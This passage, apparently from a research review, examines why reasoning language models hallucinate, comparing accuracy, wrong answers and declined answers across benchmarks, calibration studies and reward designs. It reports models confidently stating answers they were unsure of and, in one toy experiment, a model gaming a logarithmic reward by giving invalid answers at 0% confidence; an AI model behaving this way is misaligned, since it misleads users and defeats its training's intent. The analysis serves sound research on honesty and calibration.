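| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
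| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than others. The two reasoning models in the table do worse than most of the ordinary models they tested, but Gemma 3, which is not a reasoning model, does worst. They also didn't compare either reasoning model with an instruction-tuned version of the same size, so the gap could come from other differences between the developers' methods.

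The gap between the columns is more informative because it shows that R1-Distill-32B could often tell that a term was unfamiliar, but didn't use this when a question assumed the term was real. It usually recognized that a term didn't exist when asked directly, but made up a definition two times out of three when asked what the same kind of term meant.

More reasoning effort made gpt-oss-20b hallucinate less in Jung and Gonen's tests, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. The prompts may explain part of the difference. Zhao's prompt invited the model to decline, so it declined often at low effort and could decline less at higher effort. In Jung and Gonen's tests, the model at low effort already answered most of the queries that assumed the term existed. Jung and Gonen also counted only responses that reached a final answer, and at medium effort the model often ran out of tokens before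 reaching one.

These results are probably relevant to real but obscure facts too. Across models and prompts, the rate of declining to answer about invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare real names, but at only 0.32 with the rate for common ones. However, the models that declined most on invented names also tended to decline more on real ones, so some of their apparent caution was indiscriminate.

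### Which training pipelines lose factual accuracy

Guessing more often can't lower the number of right answers, so a fall in accuracy needs another explanation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts and groups them by training method.

| Training | Pairs | Change in SimpleQA accuracy | Change in TriviaQA accuracy |
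|---|---|---|---|
| supervised training on traces, then RL | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 points | +2.2 to +4.0 points |
| RL only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 points | −29.9 to −5.6 points |
| distillation only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 points | −16.0 to +1.7 points |

All four models with both stages improved on both tests. The others mostly lost accuracy, and MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but they don't report declined answers, and some of the failures weren't false statements. DeepMath-Zero, trained with RL only, was asked about a line of dialogue in the television series *House of the Dragon* and repeated the same invented quotation until it ran out of space, without ever giving an answer. A grader model found this kind of repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong responses on SimpleQA.

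The apparent effect of distillation also depends on which model is used for comparison. R1-Distill-32B answers about 7% of SimpleQA correctly in both Yao and colleagues' study and Zeng and colleagues' study. Distillation seemed to help slightly when Zeng and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 5.3%, but seemed to hurt when Yao and colleagues compared it with the base model, which scored 9.7%. The instruction-tuned model probably scored so low because it declined many questions, including some it could have answered. The base model's score is therefore a better measure of what the network had stored, and by that measure distillation reduced factual accuracy somewhat.

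It isn't clear why. The models whose weights changed most were not the ones that lost the most accuracy, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that training overwrote facts. GLM-Z1-32B had the largest weight change of the models Yao and colleagues checked, yet its accuracy rose.

They also claim that RL-only and distilled models lose their internal information about which questions they can answer. They trained a probe on each model's activations to predict whether it would answer correctly, and report that the probe's accuracy dropped to 15.5% for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero. But reversing that probe's predictions would make it right 84.5% of the time, so the low accuracy can't show that the information was gone. The published probe accuracy for each reasoning model is also identical to that model's accuracy on TriviaQA, so the table may contain the wrong numbers.

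### Long answers

When a question calls for a long answer, a model can vary both whether it answers and how many claims it makes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) split answers from six test sets into claims and checked each one against web search results. Factual precision is the share of claims that the search results support.

| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer |
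|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |

QwQ's results are consistent with a model that attempts more, since it made more correct claims and more false ones. R1's are not, because its precision fell by 10 points and it made fewer correct claims than V3. This is surprising, given that R1 answers more short questions correctly. R1 may be worse at staying accurate over a long answer, but the comparison can't show which part of its training is responsible.

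Reasoning before a long answer does not necessarily make the answer less factual. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason first and rewarded it for factual precision and for answers that a judge model preferred to the original model's. Precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer, and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. Rewarding precision alone raised it slightly more, but the judge then preferred the original model's answers more often than not, partly because the new answers included true statements that had little to do with the question.

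### From o1 to the newest models

OpenAI drew attention to the problem in April 2025, when its system card for o3 and o4-mini reported that both hallucinated more often on PersonQA than the older o1. The last column below is 100% minus both figures, which would be the share of declined answers if both are shares of all questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
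| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

On that reading, o3's share of right answers rose 12 points and its share of wrong answers rose 17 because it declined to answer much less often. OpenAI gave a similar explanation, that o3 makes more claims overall and therefore more true and more false ones. o4-mini is different because its accuracy was also lower than o1's. It is a smaller model and probably stores fewer facts.

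AA-Omniscience can be used to track the same three outcomes in newer models. Its main index is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus the index. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even leading models scored only slightly above 0 on the index in November 2025.

The next table uses the standings that Artificial Analysis published between March and September 2026, except for three models. The figures for GPT-5 come from the original AA-Omniscience paper, and those for the two models listed after it come from an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. For these three, the share of wrong answers is calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate. All the models ran with reasoning, at a high setting where the standings list one.

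| Model | Right | Wrong (calculated) | Declined or partly right (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 24% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but gave just over half as many wrong answers, because it declined far more often. This is the opposite of the change from o1 to o3, and it shows that a strong reasoning model can decline more often without losing accuracy.

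Claude Fable 5 reached a similar share of wrong answers mostly by answering more questions correctly. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* notes that it ranked first on accuracy but only 15th on avoiding a wrong answer when it didn't have the right one. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested it with a safety mechanism that passed some questions to Claude Opus 4.8, so a small part of its score comes from that model's answers.

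Fable 5.1 then went back to guessing slightly more often. Anthropic describes the same change in its system card for the closely related Mythos 5.1, which declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score. Anthropic also reported in July 2026 that, in a surprising number of cases, Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

In September, GPT-6 Astra led Artificial Analysis' index with 44, although three Claude results had higher accuracy, the lowest of them 65%. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly, compared with 37% for GPT-5.5. Gemini 4 Carbon leads the latest standings with an index of 54. By the same reasoning, its accuracy was at most 66% and its share of wrong answers at most about 12%. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but about 22% of its answers were wrong.

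The leading models are now harder to tell apart on SimpleQA Verified, at least on accuracy. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an April 2026 system card from Anthropic, puts Claude Mythos Preview at 70.2%, close to the 72.1% Google reported for Gemini 3 Pro.

### Is reasoning training the cause?

None of these comparisons proves that making a model better at reasoning makes it less reliable on facts. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, an October survey of 312 papers and company reports, looked for a study that does. They define the effect as follows, where Δ*R* is the change in reasoning ability and Δ*F* the change in factual reliability:

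$$\Delta R > \delta_R \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta F < -\delta_F$$

Before running the test, the researchers must choose *δ<sub>R</sub>* and *δ<sub>F</sub>*, the smallest changes that count as meaningful. A single intervention must produce both changes, and the statistical uncertainty must be small enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the two occurring together.

Conditions are matched when only the factor being tested differs. A test of thinking effort must keep the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed. A test of training must start both models from the same base and control other training choices, such as the data. In either test, both versions must answer the same questions, and the same grader must score them.

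Yu and colleagues found no study that met this standard, even when they dropped the requirements for thresholds and statistical uncertainty. The pairs that Yao and colleagues compared differ in data, rewards and training method all at once. Zhao and colleagues held each model fixed, but more reasoning tokens are not the same as better reasoning, and they tested only factual questions.

This is a fair objection to the claim that reasoning training causes hallucination, but Yu and colleagues say it only leaves the claim unproven and doesn't refute it. They checked only 58 sources against the full criteria, 34 of them from the 312, so a suitable study may exist outside that set.

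DeepCoder's additional RL on code comes closer to a matched test. It raised accuracy on AIME by 11 points but left SimpleQA accuracy and the number of declined answers almost unchanged. This suggests that RL on code did little harm to factual recall, but it can't show whether such training discourages declining to answer, because the distilled model already declined almost no questions.

OpenThinker2-32B is a better test of that, because it started from an instruction-tuned model and ended up declining almost nothing, but there is no control. Any long round of supervised training in which every example ends in an answer might make a model decline less often, whether or not the examples contain reasoning. To find out, researchers could train one copy of an instruction-tuned model on long reasoning traces and another on the same questions with only the final answers, keeping the amount of training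 equal. They would then test both on math and on facts, counting right, wrong and declined answers separately.

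## What a reasoning trace can check in a derivation and in a recalled fact

The main explanation for the gap is that a model can check a derivation while it thinks but can't check a recalled fact in the same way. Consistent with this, thinking changes right answers to wrong ones more often on factual questions than on simple math. But on ordinary trivia, thinking can improve a model's calibration about as much as it does on math, so the explanation fits obscure facts better than familiar ones.

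### The checking explanation

A math problem usually contains everything the model needs to find the answer. The model can redo its arithmetic, put its answer back into the problem, or solve it a second way, and a wrong answer will often fail one of these checks. A question about a name or a date gives the model much less information to check its answer against. It can recall related facts, but these come from the same weights as the answer and may share its errors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* that longer thinking about an uncertain fact creates no new evidence. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point with the limit they derived for recalled facts, but that limit doesn't apply in math, where the question determines the answer.

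Two responses from the model trained in *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) show the difference. The model has 7 billion parameters and states its confidence twice, before thinking and after answering. In one problem, a person catches the flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have had it. The model must say how many people each person infected per round. It wrote 1 + *x* + *x*² = 196, which wrongly assumes that the first person stops infecting others after round one. The right equation is (1 + *x*)² = 196, which gives 13. The model's equation gave about 13.5, but the problem asked for a whole number. The model then tried 13 and 14 in its equation and got totals of 183 and 211. Neither was 196, which revealed that there was a mistake but not where it was. The model answered 14 anyway, but its confidence fell from 80% to 30%.

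The factual question was when San Eduardo, a municipality in Colombia, was founded. The model wrote that it had no date stored, that many towns in the region have colonial origins, and that some Colombian municipalities date only from the 20th century. It guessed 1730, and its confidence again fell from 80% to 30%. This time the model could not check its answer by substituting it back into the problem. Its confidence fell because it could not recall a date. If it had easily recalled a wrong one, nothing in the question would have contradicted it.

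A little probability shows why the quality of a check matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right before the check, *s* the chance that a right answer passes, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes. Then:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}$$

If confidence depends only on whether the answer passed, and passing raises it, then:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - f}{2}$$

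Suppose half of a model's answers are right and 95% of the right ones pass a check. If only 5% of the wrong ones pass, as might happen when the check is substitution into an equation, a pass raises the chance of being right from 50% to 95%, and AUROC is 0.95. If 85% of the wrong ones pass, because the check relies on the same faulty memory as the answer, a pass raises the chance only to 53%, and AUROC is 0.55. Repeating the second kind of check won't help much, because its errors are likely to recur.

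The most direct test would be to delete the checks from finished math traces and see whether discrimination gets worse. Yoon and colleagues ran a similar experiment, removing alternatives and backtracking, but they used traces on factual questions. The other evidence is less direct, and some of it would look the same even if the explanation were wrong.

### How often traces catch errors

Reasoning models often check their work but seldom change a finished answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) examines what models write after they reach their first candidate answer. Over 90% of these reflections confirmed the candidate, and the share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. The checking explanation can still hold, because a check can make a model's confidence more accurate without changing its answer. In the flu problem, the check left the wrong answer in place but showed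 that the answer was probably wrong.

Many useful checks also come earlier, before the model has an answer to revise. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) tracks individual steps within traces. When a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. The corrected steps were also more likely to feed into a correct final answer (20%, compared with 5% for the originals). Traces therefore contain checks that work, but neither study measured how these checks affect confidence.

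*Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether a reasoning trace helps a model check a derivation. The researchers showed Qwen2.5-7B growing portions of its own solution to a MATH problem and asked each time whether the model could solve the problem correctly. As the model saw more of the solution, its probability of answering "yes" moved toward 0 or 1. But the reported AUROC measures how well the early probabilities predicted the model's own final yes or no. This result shows that the model settled on a yes or no, which could also happen if it became confident in a wrong solution.

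### How thinking helps a model remember

Thinking can help recall. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off. They used SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions such as who wrote a certain book. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question and measured the chance that at least one of *k* samples was right.

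Thinking raised this score for every model on both sets, often by more at larger *k*. The score nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. The models therefore had facts in their weights that they almost never produced when answering directly. The few questions labeled as needing reasoning or several steps benefited no more than the rest, so the gain didn't come from breaking complicated questions into steps.

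To find out how reasoning traces improve accuracy, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original trace. Accuracy on a single attempt went up even though the replacement text contained nothing about the question.

| Trace | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
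| the model's own | 27.9% | 56.9% |

(The last row leaves out 25 and 39 of the questions, so the comparison is slightly uneven.)

Writing the filler sentence only once helped less, which suggests that the model uses the extra tokens for computation that never appears in the text. For example, Gemini gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when it answered directly, but got it right both after a trace with no useful information and after filler of similar length. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

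Filler contains no checks, yet on single attempts it recovered most of the gain in accuracy. A model can therefore answer more factual questions correctly after thinking without having verified anything.

With many samples, the filler performed clearly worse than real traces. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to Gemini with thinking off. These facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking and worked much better than filler of the same length. For example, Gemini named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. It correctly named Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler instead.

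Related facts might also help a model partly check an answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that models can sometimes recognize the right answer to a reversed question among several choices when they can't produce it. The researchers compare this to a person who can't recall a name but would know it on hearing it. A model that lists candidate answers in its trace could recognize the right one in the same way.

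It's unclear how common this is. *The Future of Facts* (2026) tests whether models verify facts better than they generate them. Earlier researchers had found no such advantage for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions. In the paper's experiments with made-up facts, the advantage was robust, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. If the same is true of real facts, a model can check some of the facts it recalls but not others, and we can't tell which from the subject of the question.

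### When the related facts are false

A model can also invent the related facts it uses. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, with web search, check every fact in 100 traces per question. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct. They left out traces that had no facts or had facts the checker couldn't confirm or refute.

| Share of correct final answers | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
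|---|---|---|
| clean traces | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| traces with a false fact | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces on the same question. For questions with at least ten traces containing a false fact and at least ten without one, they plotted accuracy in the first group against accuracy in the second. The fitted line had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. They take a slope below 1 to mean that false facts lower accuracy even when difficulty is equal.

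This comparison is better than the pooled one, but the slope is hard to interpret. Each question's accuracy in clean traces is an estimate, sometimes from as few as ten traces, and random error in that estimate can pull the slope below 1 even if false facts don't reduce accuracy. The average difference in accuracy within questions would have been clearer. It is also uncertain whether a false fact leads the model to a wrong answer, or the model settles on a wrong answer first and then invents facts to support it. Inserting a false fact into a clean trace and having the model answer again would distinguish these explanations.

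The model often fails to detect that a fact it has just written is false, as the checking explanation would predict. The checks that did find false facts used web search, which provides evidence from outside the model's memory. Even with that help, keeping only traces with correct facts would have raised Gemini's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified only from 27.9% to 31.3%. Gekhman and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their results show how a trace affects the answer, but not whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

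### Right without thinking, wrong with it

If a model can check math but not facts, thinking should rarely change a right answer to a wrong one in math, but should do so more often on factual questions. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of five sizes with thinking off and on. One question was which country administers Christmas Island. The model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

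The next table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, give the share of wrong answers that thinking corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong.

| Question set | Right without thinking | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 52% | 25% | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 39% | 15% | 21% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 22% | 9% | 21% |
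| GSM8K (simple math) | 90% | 60% | 1% |

Thinking corrected a far larger share of wrong answers on math than on the factual sets, and it changed almost none of the right math answers to wrong ones. This tests the explanation, because the same models could have shown the opposite pattern. But GSM8K is also much easier for Qwen3-8B than the factual sets, which could explain some of the difference. Comparing models of different sizes reduces this problem. Without thinking, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, got 74% of GSM8K right, and thinking changed 2% of those answers to wrong ones. The 32-billion-parameter model got 61% of TriviaQA right, and thinking changed 10% of those to wrong ones. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference, although these are different models.

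A bigger concern is that some answers may have changed by chance. Wang and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, so a model that is unsure of a fact might answer Australia once and the United Kingdom the next time, even if thinking did no harm. On Natural Questions, 9.4% of all answers changed from wrong to right with thinking and 8.1% changed from right to wrong, which is close to the equal split expected from two random draws. Having the model answer every question twice without thinking would have shown how many changes to expect by chance, but they don't report doing this.

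A training experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that at least some of the harm is real. Reinforcement learning on traces normally compares each attempt with others that also used thinking. They added direct answers to the comparison, so a trace that led to a wrong answer scored worse when the model did better without thinking. For Qwen3-4B, this reduced the share of spoiled answers on all three factual sets, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions barely changed it. Math accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly.

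The traces for the spoiled answers often contained phrases such as "But wait". Rechecking can reveal a mistake in math because the model can test its steps, but on a factual question it can lead the model to abandon a fact it had recalled correctly.

### Asking models whether they can solve a problem

A model might be able to predict whether it will answer a question correctly without checking anything. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested 20 models for this ability, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before each model had to answer a question, they asked it whether it could do so correctly. The six benchmarks included MATH and SQuAD, a reading test that becomes a test of general knowledge when the passages are removed.

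On SQuAD, the models mostly agreed about which questions were hard. The researchers treated each yes or no as a sign of whether a model's hidden confidence was above or below its own threshold, and estimated how this confidence correlated between models. One shared difficulty scale accounted for about 55% of the variation. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to look before they said no.

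This shared scale followed actual performance only loosely. Its correlation with the models' shared performance scale was 0.59 across all SQuAD questions, but 0.23 on the questions that divided the models. Claude 3 Haiku's own confidence, sampled 20 times per question, predicted its right answers on SQuAD less well (AUROC 0.622) than the average confidence of all the models did (AUROC 0.750). A model's confidence about a fact seems to depend more on how obscure the question looks than on whether that particular model can answer it correctly.

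Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models in which one predicted it could answer a question and the other predicted it couldn't, to see whether the confident one was more likely to be right. They measured this with Kendall's *τ*, a correlation that is 0 if confidence is unrelated to which model will do better. The average was only 0.037 on SQuAD, and the correlation vanished among models of similar accuracy. On MATH, the average was 0.072 and the correlation did not vanish among such models, which looked like genuine self-knowledge.

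The signal on MATH came almost entirely from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median *τ* was 0.129. This was because the reasoning models often judged whether they could solve a problem by solving it in the short explanation they had to give with their yes or no.

This fits the checking explanation well, since a model that has worked through a problem has something to base its confidence on. But it isn't a clean test, because the researchers identified solving by signs such as equations and numbered steps, and would have missed a model that recalled the answer to a factual question without showing those signs. Pairs of reasoning models also showed no significant signal on MATH. Moran and Whiting expected this, since both models can solve the problem while answering. Yet if each model could detect its own failed attempts, the difference in confidence should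 still have predicted which one was right. Perhaps these models disagreed on too few problems to show it, or didn't detect their failed attempts.

The study also trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from the wording of a model's explanation, such as its length and hedges. A classifier trained on one math benchmark worked moderately well on the other, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68. Transfer between math and factual recall was near chance, which might mean that signs of error differ between a derivation and a recalled fact. But poor transfer isn't specific to the divide between math and facts, since a classifier trained on LegalBench, which the researchers group with the recall tasks, also scored only 0.51 on SQuAD.

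### Confidence before and after answering

If working through a math problem produces evidence that recalling a fact doesn't, confidence estimates should improve more from before to after answering on math than on factual recall. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* reports this pattern, but it depends on a single model. The table shows AUROC before and after answering. The values for the five open models are averages of the published figures.

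| Model | Factual recall | Math |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Five open models | 0.61 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.62 |

Only Claude gained much more on math than on facts, while all five open models gained more on facts. The Claude and GPT-5.4 figures in this table match those from Kale's before-and-after study to two decimals, so the two studies probably don't provide independent evidence of Claude's large gain.

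Probes trained on the open models' internal activations to predict correctness showed a similar pattern. Their scores rose from 0.696 before the model answered to 0.756 afterward on facts, but only from 0.634 to 0.668 on math. Producing an answer seems to give these models at least as much information about a recalled fact as about a calculation. They may have done little long reasoning, so this is weaker evidence about reasoning models.

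*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how early in a response a model's activations reveal whether the answer will be right. On average, this happened later for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which would make sense if the evidence builds up as the model works. Much of the difference comes from the simple problems of GSM8K, where the signals appeared 30% to 60% of the way through the response. On the hardest MATH problems, which should need the most work, they appeared after only 5% to 15%. The researchers have no confirmed explanation for these early signals, and the checking explanation doesn't account for them.

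CALIBER offers a better comparison because its models think before answering and state their confidence both times. Finlay and colleagues point out that the two numbers answer different questions. Before thinking, the model should ask "can I solve this?", and afterward "is this answer right?" With *x* for the question, *z* for the trace, *ŷ* for the answer and *c* = 1 if it is correct:

$$p_{\text{before}} = P(c = 1 \mid x), \qquad p_{\text{after}} = P(c = 1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

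If both are perfectly calibrated, the average of the second over many attempts must equal the first:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_{\text{after}} \mid x\bigr] = p_{\text{before}}$$

Thinking can't change a well-calibrated model's average confidence, though it can raise confidence on some attempts and lower it on others. If thinking produced no evidence about a fact, the model's confidence would be the same before and after thinking on every attempt.

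Finlay and colleagues trained the models on math to estimate both their chance of solving a problem and the chance that a particular answer was right. The reward for the first estimate depended on the share of 32 attempts that succeeded, and the reward for the second depended on whether that answer was right. The table shows how much higher the models' average confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones, calculated from the published averages, along with AUROC after answering.

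| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Difference before | Difference after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | math | 78% | 16 points | 29 points | 0.806 |
| 7B | TriviaQA | 63% | 13 points | 27 points | 0.809 |
| 7B | SimpleQA | 5% | 6 points | 13 points | 0.669 |
| 30B | math | 82% | 2 points | 22 points | 0.797 |
| 30B | TriviaQA | 57% | 1 point | 27 points | 0.857 |
| 30B | SimpleQA | 5% | 0 points | 9 points | 0.673 |

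On TriviaQA, the confidence that models stated after thinking and answering separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as it did on math. This is the clearest evidence against a simple version of the checking explanation, in which a trace can help a model judge derivations but not recalled facts. These models were specially trained to state their confidence, so ordinary reasoning models may not do as well, but the information must have been available for the trained models to use.

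One trace suggests where the calibration gain on factual questions comes from. Asked whose secretary Della Street was, the 7B model began at 20% confidence. It then recalled the television series *Perry Mason* and the actress who played Street, and ended at 90%. It wrote that it would double-check, but only repeated the claim. The gain probably came from recalling the answer quickly, with details that fit. Such recall is evidence that an answer is correct when the model is reliable on the subject. On SimpleQA, where these models answer almost nothing correctly, a false answer may come with details that fit equally well, and the gains were much smaller.

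Keeping the two questions separate also matters in training. Finlay and colleagues swapped the rewards, so that the first number was trained to predict whether the single answer was correct and the second to predict the overall success rate. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.082 to 0.128 for the 7B model and from 0.111 to 0.256 for the 30B model, while AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for both. The swapped models' numbers still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well, but they matched actual accuracy less closely.

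## How right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing

A right-or-wrong reward gives a model credit for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so training with it favors guessing over declining. This helps explain why many reasoning models decline so few factual questions. It explains their overconfidence less well, because the reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, and training with it has made some models better calibrated and others worse.

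### Why a guess is never worse than declining

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability *p* of being right. Answering earns 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is *p*, while declining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves this for any grading scheme that scores every response 1 or 0 and scores declining 0.

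Their argument concerns benchmarks, not training rewards. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer, while the tenth may give some. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, which favors models that guess. Wu and colleagues apply the argument to reinforcement learning, where the effect is more direct because the reward changes the model's weights. Scoring wrong answers as −1 doesn't discourage guessing if declining also scores −1.

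Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* with each question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then:

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *p* exceeds *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold. A guess with a 6% chance of being right, about the accuracy of the smaller models that Zeng and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, is worth 0.06 under a right-or-wrong reward, slightly more than declining. At a threshold of 0.75, an error loses 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), so the same guess is worth 0.06 − 0.94 × 3 = −2.76.

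Telling current models about the penalty for wrong answers makes them decline more questions, but they still answer too many. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, gave SimpleQA to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points for each wrong answer. The models declined more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right.

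The researchers also tried a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. On the ordinary questions, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

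### Rewarding honest confidence

Instead of discouraging guesses, a developer can reward the model for saying how uncertain they are. Damani and colleagues subtract the squared confidence error from the right-or-wrong reward. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* for the stated confidence:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

The expected squared error is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), as with the Brier score, so the expected reward is:

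$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the true chance of being right. The expected reward is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and never has to give up accuracy for calibration. A guess with a 6% chance of being right earns 0.0036 on average if the model states 6% confidence, and −0.79 if it states 95%. Declining to answer earns 0, slightly less than guessing at 6% confidence, so this reward teaches a model to state low confidence in its guesses rather than withhold them.

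Wu and colleagues arrive at the same reward by starting from penalties. The model states a confidence *q*, and they treat its answer as declined whenever the threshold *t* is above *q*. They rescale the scores so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a declined one 2*t* − 1, then average over all thresholds:

$$\int_0^q (2c-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = c - (q-c)^2$$

Rewarding honest confidence is thus the same as training for every penalty at once. Wu and colleagues first tried a more obvious method, putting a random threshold in each prompt and applying the matching penalty. This failed because the model declined to answer about equally often whatever the threshold was, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty.

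Some ways of scoring confidence can backfire when combined with a reward for correctness. The logarithmic score charges −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, so the charge has no upper limit. Taken alone, it also favors honesty. But if a developer subtracts it from the right-or-wrong reward, an answer with honest confidence earns on average:

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

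For a 6% guess this is −0.17, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger reward for correct answers lowers that threshold but never removes it.

Damani and colleagues produced this failure in a toy task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer, −1. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to answer −1 with 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. The same reward did not cause this collapse on HotpotQA, so the risk depends on the task.

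### Why guessing does more harm on facts

Guessing does less harm in math because more work can turn a guess into a solution. A model that starts with no idea can try small cases, find a method and check the result. In tests by Wang and colleagues, thinking corrected a much larger share of wrong answers on simple math than on factual questions. If a model never learned a fact, thinking can't supply it, and a guess is right only by luck. Always answering therefore does little harm on problems that a model can often solve, but on obscure facts it mostly adds false answers.

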